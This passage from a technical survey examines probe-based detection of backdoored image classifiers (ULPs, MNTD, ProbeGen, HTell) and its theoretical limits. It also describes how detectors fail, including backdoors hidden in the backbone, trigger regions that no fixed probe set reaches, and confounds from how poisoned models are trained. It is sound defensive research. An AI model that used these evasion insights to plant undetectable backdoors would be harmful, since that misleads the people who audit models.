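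| Networks | 1 noise image | 5 noise images | 10 noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Traffic signs, VGG-type networks | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-type networks | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

On MNIST, a single image of noise works surprisingly well. On the other datasets, noise is not much better than guessing. Ten optimised patterns, by contrast, reached between 0.90 and 1.00 on all five sets of networks.

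Most of the low scores are nevertheless a little too high to be pure chance. With the 1,000 traffic-sign test networks, the AUC of a detector that only guesses would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.02, so a score of 0.61 is well outside that range. The backdoor seems to affect the network's response to arbitrary input, but too weakly to be of practical use. On CIFAR-10, with 200 test networks, the typical error is about 0.04, so the differences between scores from 0.59 to 0.68 may mean very little.

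Adding more noise images made detection on MNIST worse, although ten images provide more information than one. Kolouri and colleagues offer no explanation. One possible reason is that the softmax classifier has 20 weights with one image and 200 with ten. With only 900 training models, it may have overfitted to the additional logits. The result could also be partly due to chance in which noise images were drawn, since the paper gives one figure per setting and no spread over repeated draws.

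The success of noise on MNIST also depended on heavy poisoning. Kolouri and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate in steps, from a third of the training data to one poisoned image for every hundred clean ones, and repeated the test with five noise images and five optimised ones. The detection score for noise fell to almost 60%, while the score for the optimised patterns stayed above 95%. Poisoning a third of the training data apparently alters the network so much that almost any input can reveal the backdoor. Real attackers have good reason to use fewer poisoned images, so the results at low poisoning rates are more informative about the value of optimisation.

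Optimisation did not help in every setting. With a single pattern, the optimised image scored the same as noise on MNIST (0.94) and no better than noise on the ResNet-type sign classifiers (0.55 against 0.56). On those sign classifiers, the advantage appeared only with five or more patterns. The optimised patterns also had the smoothness penalty, so the gap between the two methods cannot be attributed to optimisation alone.

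### Tuned and untuned queries in MNTD

Xu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, since MNTD's queries have no smoothness penalty. When they left the queries at their random starting values and trained only the meta-classifier, the AUC fell by up to 30%. They attribute this to random queries often being inputs on which poisoned and clean models are likely to behave alike.

The tuned queries for MNIST also developed more local structure, even though the objective had no term encouraging it. Xu and colleagues suggest this happened because most of the training triggers were small patches. The structure is so faint that they had to increase the contrast fivefold to make it visible in print.

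Another of their experiments was in effect the opposite test. For a version of MNTD meant to resist informed attackers, they gave the meta-classifier random weights, froze it and tuned only the queries. Over nine combinations of task and attack, this version had an average AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.97 when they tuned both parts. The largest drop was on CIFAR-10 with blended triggers, from 0.95 to 0.84, but on some tasks it did better than the standard version. Tuned queries can therefore make up for an untrained classifier, at least when the tuning takes that classifier into account, but training an ordinary meta-classifier does not always make up for untuned queries.

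### When learned probes do no better than synthetic ones

Results from outside backdoor detection are less favourable to optimisation. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* compares learned and unlearned probes on four collections of networks. In two of them, each network stores a picture of a digit or an item of clothing. It takes a position in the picture as input and returns the brightness there, so a probe is a point in the picture. The other two consist of small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and the task is to predict how accurate each one is on new images.

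The unlearned probes were random points for the stored pictures and "dead leaves" images for the image classifiers. Dead leaves images are computer-generated and have some structure, but look nothing like photographs. The researchers trained only the classifier that reads the responses. Overall, the unlearned probes performed about as well as the learned ones. On the clothing pictures they were more accurate, at 83.2% against 78.4% with 64 probes and 85.6% against 80.8% with 128. The learned probes were slightly ahead on one of the two collections of image classifiers.

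The paper attributes the problem to overfitting. The learned images had fine, almost adversarial patterns, similar to the changes attackers make to a picture to fool a network. Such patterns can cause strong responses in the training models without revealing much about new models.

There are several reasons why this result need not contradict the findings for ULPs and MNTD:

- **The property is easier to see.** An inaccurate classifier tends to give less decided answers on almost any image. A predictor that knew only how spread out each network's class probabilities were still ranked the networks well by accuracy. A backdoor, by contrast, is meant to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged.
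- **There were many more probes.** With 64 or 128 random probes, some are likely to be informative. ULPs and MNTD use ten at most, so each one matters more.
- **The unlearned images were better.** Dead-leaves images have edges and regions of even colour, to which image classifiers respond. The noise in the ULP experiment has neither.

The third difference points to a gap in the evidence on backdoors. Kolouri and colleagues and Xu and colleagues compared their patterns only with noise, not with structured synthetic images or ordinary photographs. Earlier work by Oh and colleagues found that optimised images did better than ordinary ones, but the task was inferring a network's design. Optimised patterns clearly beat noise at detecting backdoors, but they may have a smaller lead over a well-chosen set of fixed images.

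### A shared linear generator

The remedy in *Deep Linear Probe Generators* is a method called ProbeGen, which keeps the optimisation but takes away the free pixels. Each probe $p_i$ comes from a short list of numbers $z_i$, its code, through a generator $G$ that all the probes share:

$$p_i = G(z_i)$$

Training adjusts the codes, the generator and the classifier together. A code has 32 numbers, and a colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072. For images, the generator has five or six convolutional layers. It starts from a very small grid and doubles the height and width at each layer. One value in an early layer affects a whole region of the final image, so neighbouring pixels are linked from the start. This makes rough patterns harder to produce, whereas total variation discourages them with a penalty.

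Most image generators have a non-linear function between layers, such as one that sets all negative values to zero. ProbeGen leaves these functions out. Without them, the layers multiply out to a single matrix:

$$G(z) = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1\, z = Wz$$

Every probe is therefore a weighted mixture of the same 32 images, plus one fixed image if the layers have offsets. A non-linear generator can produce a much wider range of probes, so it can more easily fit features that the training models have only by chance. In the paper's experiments, removing the non-linear functions reduced overfitting and improved the results.

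A stack of linear layers can be replaced by a single matrix that does the same job, but the stack learns differently. Suppose a single weight $w$ is the product of two factors, $w = uv$, and gradient descent adjusts the factors. If both equal $\sqrt{w}$, a small step changes $w$ by an amount proportional to $2w$ times the gradient. A weight of 1 then moves a hundred times as fast as a weight of 0.01 under the same gradient. Directions with strong and consistent support from the data grow quickly, while weak ones stay near zero for a long time. Depth thus favours simple solutions without any explicit penalty. The convolutional structure matters too, since a generator made of fully connected layers did consistently worse.

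The following table compares ProbeGen with directly optimised probes. Both methods use 128 probes, and the results are averages over five runs. The last two rows give Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that the method ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order.

| Task | Free probes | ProbeGen |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the stored digit (accuracy) | 95.5% | 98.4% |
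| Recognise the stored clothing (accuracy) | 80.8% | 87.7% |
| Rank networks by accuracy, first collection (τ) | 0.936 | 0.957 |
| Rank networks by accuracy, second collection (τ) | 0.889 | 0.932 |

ProbeGen also needs fewer probes. On the clothing task, 32 of its probes beat 128 free ones by almost four percentage points. But optimising with the generator added only about two percentage points over random probes, which reached 85.6% on that task without any optimisation.

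### Generators and backdoors

None of the four tasks involves backdoors, and there appears to be no published test of ProbeGen on poisoned models. Researchers in weight-space learning have begun to work on backdoor detection, mostly by reading the weights. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) trained detectors on networks with patch, blended and warped triggers. They cite ProbeGen as an alternative that avoids the computation needed to process every weight, but their backdoor experiment includes no probe-based method.

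The closest recent use of a generator is in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026). In a semantic backdoor, the attacker trains the network to assign some unrelated kind of natural image to the target class, for instance by adding photographs of an extra category to the training data. The images need no added pattern. In the mystery shopping scenario, a consumer authority orders a model from a provider and checks it against reference models it has trained itself, typically 14 clean and 14 poisoned.

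Berta and colleagues generate test images for each suspect network in two steps:

1. Take a training image and search for a set of activations in the last hidden layer that the network confidently assigns to the same class, but that differs as much as possible from the activations for that image.
2. Train a small convolutional generator until its output image produces those activations in the network.

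The generator keeps the image realistic, and the first step steers the image towards inputs that belong to the class only because of a backdoor. The authority then measures how much the suspect's outputs on ten such images per class differ from those of the clean reference models. Unlike with ULPs, the authority has to make new images for every suspect, which requires access to the suspect's weights.

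Berta and colleagues compared the generated images with real test images and with random noise. The table shows Youden's J for networks with ordinary training. J is the share of poisoned models that the test catches plus the share of clean models that it passes, minus 1, so guessing gives 0 and a perfect test gives 1.

| Networks | Generated images | Real test images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
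| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| ConvNeXt V2, CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Each row rests on 28 networks, so one more mistake lowers J by about 0.07, and small differences mean little. The generated images never beat the real ones, however, and on ConvNeXt they did worse than noise. Berta and colleagues still recommend generated images as the option that generalises best, provided the authority asks the provider for adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed images). A prior that makes inputs realistic does not guarantee better detection, and ordinary images can be a strong baseline. How far this carries over to ULPs is uncertain, because semantic backdoors already respond to natural images and the test measures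 a distance instead of training a classifier on the responses.

The random vectors that Yu and colleagues feed into a network's last layers need no optimisation. For probe images, a direct comparison of noise, structured synthetic images, free pixels and a linear generator on the same poisoned models is still missing. It would take little work, because Kolouri and colleagues have released their trained networks and the tuning is quick.

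## Why can a pattern without the trigger reveal a backdoor?

With tuned patterns, a meta-classifier detects poisoned networks even when none of its training models had their triggers. Those networks must share something with the poisoned training models, and there are three possible explanations. The patterns may contain pieces of many triggers. Poisoning may change much more about a network than its response to its own trigger. Or the meta-classifier may have learned to recognise by-products of how researchers make poisoned models.

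All of these explanations could be partly right, but they have different implications for a defender. If the patterns work as collections of triggers, they should miss a trigger unlike any in the training models. If poisoning causes a broad change in the network, the patterns should catch any backdoor that causes that change. If the meta-classifier relies on by-products, it could miss a carefully made backdoor and flag a clean network with an unusual training history.

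### Patterns as collections of triggers

Kolouri and colleagues favour the explanation that each universal litmus pattern (ULP) becomes "a collection of a wide variety of triggers" during optimisation. A convolutional network recognises an object by a combination of salient features, almost regardless of where they are in the image, and a poisoned network has learned that the trigger is a key feature of the target class. In their account, a poisoned network is therefore likely to respond to a ULP.

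The toy example of the tuning procedure works this way. Its probe ended at (−0.08, 0.47, 0.47) and detected both poisoned training models, but it would miss a model that returns $z_1 + 3z_4$, because no training model responds to the fourth pixel. Known triggers alone therefore cannot explain why a probe detects an unrelated one.

A shared response can explain why a detector catches a backdoor related to one it was trained on. For example, a poisoned model that returns $z_1 + z_2 + 3z_4$ shares a little of its response with a training model. It scores −0.08 + 0.47 = 0.39, which gives a probability of 0.60 that it is poisoned.

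The triggers in the ULP experiments were related in this sense. Within each dataset, the training and test patches had the same size and hard edges, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they were always in one of the four corners. Two random black-and-white 5×5 patches match on half their pixels on average. A convolutional filter that responds to one patch may well respond to parts of another.

The backdoors in those experiments were source-specific. A network that changes its answer only for a stop sign with a sticker should not react to a pattern of stickers without a stop sign. In practice, though, the trigger can also affect images of other classes. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) cites earlier work in which it sent many such images to the target class. The usual training set contains no correctly labeled images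 of those other classes with the trigger, so training does little to make the backdoor depend on the features of the source class. When Yang and colleagues added such images, the attack became more precise and substantially harder to detect. Kolouri and colleagues describe no such addition, so the trigger alone may have had a considerable effect in their poisoned models.

Kolouri and colleagues present the idea as an intuition and do not test it. One test would be to cut small patches out of the finished patterns, paste them onto ordinary images and count how often poisoned networks switch to their target class. If the patterns are collections of triggers, poisoned networks should switch much more often than clean ones.

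### A larger region for the target class

The idea that poisoning changes a network more broadly starts from its last layers. An image classifier consists of a backbone, which turns the image into a list of features $h$, and a head, which turns the features into logits. If the head is a single linear layer, the logit of class $i$ is

$$z_i = w_i^{\top} h + b_i$$

where $w_i$ is the class's list of weights and $b_i$ its offset. Suppose that a trigger changes the features from $h$ to $h + \delta$. For the attack to succeed with a margin $\Delta$, the target class $t$ has to beat every other class $j$:

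$$(w_t - w_j)^{\top} h \;+\; (w_t - w_j)^{\top}\delta + (b_t - b_j) \;>\; \Delta$$

The first term reflects how the network ordinarily classifies the image. For a stop sign, with $j$ as the stop-sign class, it is strongly negative because the network classifies the sign correctly, so the other terms have to outweigh it. Yu and colleagues note that $\delta$ tends to be nearly perpendicular to the features of ordinary images, so $w_t^{\top}\delta$ starts close to zero and the trigger contributes almost nothing. Training can make up the difference by lengthening $w_t$, changing a few of its components or raising $b_t$. These changes also affect inputs without the trigger, so the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target class tends to grow or change shape.

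A companion paper from the same group adds an account of how training does this. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, give the gradients of the cross-entropy loss for one triggered image:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - 1)(h + \delta), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_t} = p_t - 1$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives the target class. Early in training $p_t$ is small, so a step of size $\eta$ adds almost $\eta(h+\delta)$ to the weights and almost $\eta$ to the offset. These updates shrink only once the network has learned the backdoor.

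A small example shows why random input can then be informative. Suppose that the head receives three features, each between 0 and 1, and has two classes. In the clean network, class A has the logit $4h_1$ and class B has $4h_2$. An image of class B with features (0, 1, 0) gets logits of 0 and 4. The trigger sets $h_3$, which neither class uses, to 1. Backdoor training could make A win when the trigger is present by changing A's logit to $4h_1 + 6h_3$, so that the same image with the trigger gets logits of 6 and 4. If we draw the three features uniformly at random, the clean head assigns half of the draws to each class, while the backdoored head assigns 8/9 of them to A. The draws reveal the change without targeting $h_3$ because a random vector usually contains some of every feature.

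### HTell's test with random vectors

Yu and colleagues turned this argument into a detector called HTell. It skips the backbone and works as follows:

1. Send a small batch of noise images through the backbone to learn the rough range of the features.
2. Draw random feature vectors, uniformly between 0 and 1 for most networks whose features cannot be negative, and from a Gaussian distribution for most of the others.
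3. Feed them to the head and average the probability of each class over all the vectors.
4. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, flag the network and name that class as the target.

For one architecture, HTell replaces the average with the square root of the summed squares of each class's probabilities, which gives more weight to occasional strong responses. HTell needs no images or gradients, but it does need examples of backdoored models. Yu and colleagues chose the distribution, statistic and threshold for each architecture using 85 clean and 485 poisoned models.

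The benchmark used to test HTell contains more than 6,000 poisoned and over 700 clean models, with 21 kinds of attack, 14 architectures and four datasets. In the main part of the benchmark, 4,850 poisoned and 426 clean models that were not used for calibration, HTell detected 99.03% of the poisoned models and flagged nine (2.11%) of the clean ones. The triggers included patches, warps and input-specific patterns, so the effect on the head evidently does not depend on one kind of trigger.

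The choice of random vectors matters a lot. Yu and colleagues tried both distributions on four architectures, and the table compares the better distribution with the worse one for each architecture.

| Architecture | Better distribution | Backdoors found with it | Backdoors found with the other | Clean models flagged with it | Clean models flagged with the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Uniform | 99.1% | 81.3% | 1.1% | 8.2% |
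| EfficientNet | Gaussian | 96.8% | 62.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| VGG16 | Uniform | 98.7% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| PreactResNet18 | Gaussian | 98.1% | 57.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |

With the wrong distribution, the test misses between a fifth and two fifths of the backdoors. Apparently, the larger region can be detected only from the part of feature space that the network actually uses.

A comparison of two detection statistics also supports the idea of a broad shift. The average probability detected 98.99% of the backdoors and flagged 5.2% of the clean models, while the highest logit that each class reached detected 83.71% and flagged 13.0%. If a backdoor affected only a few extreme directions, the highest logit should detect it best.

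HTell's misses are also informative:

- **Light poisoning weakens the signal.** On three sizes of ResNet with patch triggers, HTell found all 48 backdoors at a poisoning rate of 10%, 46 of 48 at 5% and 43 of 48 at 1%. (At such low rates, the different ways of calculating the figure hardly matter.)
- **Some attacks produce no single peak.** In an all-to-all attack every class is a target, so no class stands out. A clean-label attack, which alters images but leaves their labels correct, may not produce a peak either. For both, Yu and colleagues had to use a variant that compares a network's whole list of class averages with the average list for clean models. It detected 693 of 700 all-to-all backdoors and flagged 8 of 210 clean models.
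- **The head need not change at all.** HTell missed most backdoors when the attacker froze the head and put the whole backdoor into the backbone.

The all-to-all result suggests that the growth of one region is only the most common form of a more general disturbance. Weight measurements also suggest this. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) reported that a backdoor leaves a signature in the weights. Its test, which looks for a class whose average weight in the final layer is unusually high, detected 98% of the poisoned networks in a varied collection of more than 650 models. When Yu and colleagues tried the test on their own models, it detected only 57.78% of the backdoored ones and flagged 15.51% of the clean ones. With patch triggers on CIFAR-10, it found every backdoor in GoogleNet but none in PreactResNet18.

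Yu, Fang and colleagues found an explanation in the final layers of individual networks. Some networks had clearly larger weights for the target class. A ResNet18 with a blended trigger had a larger offset instead, and two PreactResNet18 models had only a longer lower tail in the distribution of the target's weights. Their detector combined many such measurements and found 97.17% of backdoors at a false-positive rate of 0.95%.

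Larger weights across the whole network are not a reliable sign of a backdoor either, even though a poisoned network has to react strongly to a small trigger. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested this on image classifiers from the TrojAI programme. The average size of a network's weight matrices separated clean from poisoned models no better than chance. A classifier given the size of each matrix separately reached 64% accuracy, so the sizes contain some information, though Huster and colleagues had no strong explanation for why.

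### From random vectors to tuned images

HTell's results show that many backdoors change the head in a way that untargeted input can reveal, but not that ULPs or MNTD detect the same change. A probe image reaches the head only through the backbone, which may map most noise images to a narrow range of features. That could explain why noise images did poorly in the ULP experiments on CIFAR-10 while random feature vectors worked well on other CIFAR-10 networks. If so, tuning would find images whose features fall in the affected region. However, the two sets of networks had different attacks and architectures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

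A shared response of this kind would solve the problem in the toy example. Suppose every poisoned model also responds weakly to a fifth pixel, whatever its trigger, so that the two training models return $z_1 + 3z_2 + z_5$ and $z_1 + 3z_3 + z_5$. Two steps of the same size as before also raise $z_5$ to 0.30. An unseen poisoned model that returns $z_1 + 3z_4 + z_5$ then gets a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.47 for a clean model and 0.82 for the poisoned training models. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so even this small gap yields a perfect AUC if every poisoned model scores above every clean one.

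The classifier for ULPs adds up weighted logits, so it can use a raised target logit only indirectly. Each step of cross-entropy training pushes the logits up and down by amounts that cancel out, so if the target's logit rises, the others fall by about the same total. If the classifier gave every class the same weight, its output would therefore barely change. Giving class 3 a higher weight would improve detection of backdoors aimed at class 3 but worsen it for the rest. With several patterns, the optimisation can make each one sensitive to different target classes. This may partly explain why one pattern reached an AUC of only 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and five reached 0.99.

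Classes also differ in how easy they are to recognise, which can hide a backdoor or imitate one. Yang and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier in which the weights of each ordinary class are a sum of its training examples, with non-negative factors $\gamma_i$. The target class has one more term:

$$w_t = \sum_i \gamma_i\, y_i + \alpha\, b$$

The $y_i$ are clean examples of the target class, and $b$ is an example with the trigger. If poisoning is light, $\alpha$ is small. If another class has very distinctive features, its sum may be as large as the target's, and in a clean network that class may look like a target. The proposed remedy is to search only for inputs that share nothing with the ordinary features of the class under test. In the linear case, only the target class then has a nonzero score.

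HTell applies one threshold to whichever class scores highest, so it is vulnerable to this problem. A meta-classifier can in principle handle it better, because it is trained on hundreds of clean models for the same task and can learn how strongly each class normally responds.

### By-products of making poisoned models

The fifth pixel in the toy example could have another cause, because the optimisation finds whatever separates the two groups of training models, and the groups may differ in more than the backdoor. Yu and colleagues remark that any change to the dataset or the training process may alter a network's decision regions.

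Xu and colleagues trained MNTD on clean and poisoned models, and added stamped copies of images only to the poisoned models' data. If both kinds of model train for the same number of passes over their data, the poisoned ones get up to 50% more weight updates. They also train on some images twice, with contradictory labels.

The poisoned models for ULPs were probably trained on imbalanced classes. If the default ratio of one poisoned image for every two clean ones applies to the whole training set, the target class on MNIST grows from about 10% of the labels to 40%. A network trained on such data may well favour that class when an input doesn't clearly resemble any class. A network without a backdoor may well do the same if its training data contained many images of one class.

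Such a bias toward the target class would help explain why plain noise exposed heavily poisoned MNIST models, although noise did poorly on the other datasets at the same default poisoning ratio. It cannot explain why tuned patterns worked on lightly poisoned models. With one poisoned image per hundred clean ones, the target class makes up 10.9% of the labels, barely above the normal 10%, yet five tuned patterns still scored above 95%.

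Ordinary differences between networks have caused false alarms in other detectors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for triggers in language models by comparing their weight changes with those of a few clean models. When the suspect models were trained with a different recipe from the reference models, the method flagged two of six clean models. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the method still found every backdoor. Yu and colleagues tested a detector called BARBIE on image classifiers, and it flagged 59% of 232 clean models. They suspect that it could not handle the natural variation among clean networks trained from different random starts.

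A control experiment would settle the question for probe images. It needs extra networks that have no backdoor but share parts of a poisoned model's history:

| Added to the clean training data | In common with a poisoned model | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stamped images with their correct labels | The patches and the extra training | A wrong label to associate with the patch |
| More ordinary images of one class | The larger dataset and the lopsided classes | Patches and wrong labels |
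| Ordinary images with the label of one wrong class | The wrong labels and the lopsided classes | A patch that predicts the label |

The tester would match the number of added images and weight updates, keep the same patterns and meta-classifier, and compare the scores. The by-products do not matter if the control networks score like ordinary clean ones, but if they score like poisoned ones, the published AUC largely measures training history. Khilar's experiments include something close to the first row. The models were trained on both the real trigger and decoy phrases that shared some of its wording but were paired with honest answers, so that a method could not succeed merely by detecting an unusual phrase. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind for ULPs or MNTD.

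The reverse control tests a detector on backdoors made without a poisoned training run, and HTell has passed a version of it. Yu and colleagues wrote backdoors directly into the weights of clean networks, without poisoned data, extra training or a change in class balance. With the settings from its main test, HTell detected all 64 backdoored networks and flagged none of 64 clean ones, so by-products of data poisoning cannot explain these detections. The same experiment would be easy to run on ULPs, since the edit takes milliseconds.

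A by-product of a backdoor can be a useful sign if real backdoors reliably produce it. Khilar reset all the weights that the method examines to their original values, and the trigger still worked 97% of the time, so the method had detected a by-product rather than the mechanism itself. The risk is that a by-product comes from how the researcher planted the backdoor rather than from the backdoor itself, because a real attacker may plant one differently.

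A broad change in the network is currently the best-supported explanation, but nearly all the evidence for it comes from tests on the head or the weights. Overlap between triggers probably contributes in the ULP experiments, because the patches were so similar. How much of the published accuracy comes from by-products is unknown.

### What a finite set of probes can reveal in principle

A separate question is whether the outputs on a few fixed inputs can contain enough information about a network at all. *Finite Probes Suffice* proves that they can, under certain conditions. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be a family of networks with $q$ adjustable parameters, and let $f$ be analytic, which means that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, the sigmoid or the sine qualify. Then for almost any choice of $2q+1$ probes, two networks that agree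 on all the probes agree on every input:

$$f(p_j;\theta_1) = f(p_j;\theta_2)\ \text{ for } j = 1,\dots,2q+1 \;\iff\; f(\cdot\,;\theta_1) = f(\cdot\,;\theta_2)$$

The one-parameter family $f(x;\theta) = \sin(\theta x)$ shows where the number $2q+1$ comes from. A probe at $x=1$ gives the same output for $\theta$ and $\theta + 2\pi$. In the plane of all pairs $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, the unequal pairs that this probe fails to separate form lines. A second, random probe has its own set of lines, and only the isolated points where the two sets cross remain unseparated. A third random probe separates those remaining pairs, so three probes are enough, which matches $2q+1$ for $q=1$.

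In general, a pair of networks has $2q$ parameters, and each random probe lowers the dimension of the set of confusable pairs until the set is empty. The proof applies the existing Finite Witness Theorem to the squared difference between the two networks' outputs. The bound is nearly as low as a general bound can be, because for one family of sine networks the paper constructs a whole region of probe sets of size $2q-2$ that fail.

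A second network reading the $2q+1$ outputs can therefore approximate any continuous property of the original network, at least when inputs and parameters are bounded. The theorem does not limit how large that second network may have to be. A score for how strongly some trigger can push a network towards a class could be continuous, but a yes-or-no verdict on backdoors is not, because it jumps from one value to another.

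For a network with a million parameters, the theorem requires 2,000,001 probes, but Kolouri and colleagues used at most ten. *Finite Probes Suffice* acknowledges that its bound is much larger than the number of probes used in practice. The theorem therefore does not explain why ULPs work. Identifying a network completely is much harder than sorting networks into two groups, and ten probes can be enough for sorting if the groups differ in some consistent way.

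### Why ReLU networks escape

Many image classifiers use the ReLU activation function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. It has a kink at zero, so the theorem does not apply. *Finite Probes Suffice* shows that no finite set of probes can identify all ReLU networks, using a function shaped like a pointed hat:

$$g_{c,\varepsilon}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-c+\varepsilon) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-c-\varepsilon) = \max(\varepsilon - |x-c|,\ 0)$$

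A network with three hidden neurons can compute a hat function, which is zero everywhere except within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $c$, where it rises to a peak of height $\varepsilon$. For any finite set of probes, we can place $c$ between them and make $\varepsilon$ small enough that the network returns zero on every probe. For example, with probes at 0, 0.5 and 1 and $c = 0.25$, the networks with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$ both return zero on all three probes, but at 0.25 they return 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. An analytic function cannot have this shape, because if it is zero on an interval, it is zero everywhere.

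A hat is much like an ideal backdoor because it changes the network's behaviour only in a small region that the tester does not probe. The proof therefore shows that no fixed set of probes can guarantee detection in all ReLU networks. It does not imply that real backdoors are confined to such small regions, and HTell's results suggest that most are not.

The paper also proves an approximate result for probes drawn at random from some distribution of inputs. With enough probes, it is very likely that every ReLU network that matches a given network on all of them also matches it on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that distribution. For $L$ layers, the sufficient number of probes grows roughly as $L\,q \ln q$. For a network with a million parameters, five layers and 1,000 hidden neurons, the formula gives about 54 billion probes at $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and 95% confidence.

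A result that only compares two networks' outputs over a distribution of inputs would be of little help in finding a backdoor. If the distribution consists of ordinary images, almost none of them contain the attacker's patch. A clean network and a backdoored one could give the same outputs on all the others, so they would count as practically the same under that result.

### Why hidden activations reduce the number

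A tester who can see inside the network needs far fewer probes. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so the tester can solve for the weights one layer at a time. If the activation function $\sigma$ can be inverted, as tanh can, each probe $p_j$ gives a linear equation for layer $i$:

$$\sigma^{-1}\big(x_i(p_j)\big) = W_i\, x_{i-1}(p_j) + b_i$$

Here $x_i(p_j)$ is the list of activations in layer $i$. A neuron with 100 inputs has 100 weights and one offset, so 101 probes give enough equations to find them, except in degenerate cases. The same 101 probes work for every neuron in every layer. For a network with 100 inputs and ten layers of 100 neurons, which has 101,000 parameters, the bound is 202,001 probes using only the final outputs and 101 using all the activations. For ReLU networks, where inversion is impossible, hidden activations still remove the factor $L$ from the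 approximate bound. In the earlier example, about 9 billion probes would then be enough, instead of 54 billion.

*Finite Probes Suffice* introduces HiddenProbe, a method based on this idea. It tunes the probes as usual but also collects the activations of every hidden layer. For ordinary layered networks, a separate encoder summarises each layer regardless of the order of its neurons, and a final predictor uses the summaries together with the outputs. On networks that classify photographs of house numbers, HiddenProbe ranked the networks by accuracy with a Kendall's τ of 0.957, compared with 0.873 for ProbeGen, which uses only the outputs. On networks that each store a picture of a clothing item, the gain was smaller, from 87.7% to 88.6% accuracy. HiddenProbe often matched ProbeGen with half as many probes. None of the tasks involved backdoors, but the approach might suit backdoors confined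 to the backbone, since these may show more clearly in the hidden layers than in the outputs.

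## How well do the probes detect triggers they were not trained on?

A new trigger may differ only slightly from those in the detector's training models, like a small patch with different pixels, or it may be a different kind of trigger, like one that warps the whole image. Kolouri and colleagues tested universal litmus patterns (ULPs) only on new patches. Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on several new kinds of attack as well, mostly with good results, but other researchers later found triggers that it misses.

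### New patches of a familiar kind

For the ULP results, which date from 2019 and 2020, Kolouri and colleagues made 20 trigger patches, 7×7 pixels for Tiny-ImageNet and 5×5 for the other datasets. They randomly assigned ten to the training models and ten to the test models. Each poisoned network had one trigger, which succeeded on more than 90% of images containing it. The patch was in a corner on MNIST and CIFAR-10, anywhere on the sign for traffic signs, and anywhere in the image on Tiny-ImageNet.

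The test set contained half of the MNIST and traffic-sign networks and a fifth of the CIFAR-10 networks. The last three columns of the table give the AUC on these networks for 1, 5 and 10 patterns.

| Networks | Clean and poisoned models | Class pairs also new in the test | 1 pattern | 5 patterns | 10 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 900 + 900 | No | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 + 500 | Not required | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
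| Traffic signs, VGG-type | 1,000 + 1,000 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-type | 1,000 + 1,000 | Yes | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1,000 + 1,000 | Yes | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

With five patterns, the classifier scores at least 0.88 on every set of networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, it does slightly worse with ten patterns than with five. Because that dataset has 200 classes, the extra patterns raise the number of logits from 1,000 to 2,000, which makes it easier for the classifier to overfit. The difference is small enough that another random start might reverse it.

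The five patterns classified 95.8% of the Tiny-ImageNet networks correctly. This accuracy is higher than the AUC, so the few misclassified networks must have had scores far on the wrong side of the threshold. A slightly different threshold would not have corrected most of these errors.

In the traffic-sign and Tiny-ImageNet experiments, the test models also used new combinations of source and target class. If a training model misclassified stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs, no test model did. But each class could still appear in other combinations. With 500 poisoned training models and 43 kinds of sign, each class would be the target in about 12 models on average. On Tiny-ImageNet, if the targets for 500 models were drawn at random, only about 8% of the classes would never be a target. The patterns evidently do not depend on memorised pairs of classes, but the experiments hardly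 test target classes that no training model used.

Most datasets had hundreds of poisoned test networks, but these shared only ten triggers. The AUC of 0.90 on the VGG-type sign classifiers could mean that the patterns detect all ten fairly well, but it would be the same if they detected eight perfectly and the other two no better than chance. Kolouri and colleagues give no results for individual triggers, which matter because an attacker needs only one that the patterns miss. They also designed the traffic-sign patches by hand, so the training and test patches may have more in common than patches made by different people would.

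*ArcGen* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) retested both methods on traffic-sign classifiers with patch triggers, and the results support the basic finding. On a simple convolutional architecture that also appeared among the training models, ULPs had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.94, and MNTD between 0.97 and 0.98.

### Lighter poisoning and different patch sizes

Kolouri and colleagues also tested MNIST models with fewer poisoned images than their default, at poisoned-to-clean ratios of 25%, 12%, 5% and 1%. Five patterns kept a detection score above 95% even at 1%.

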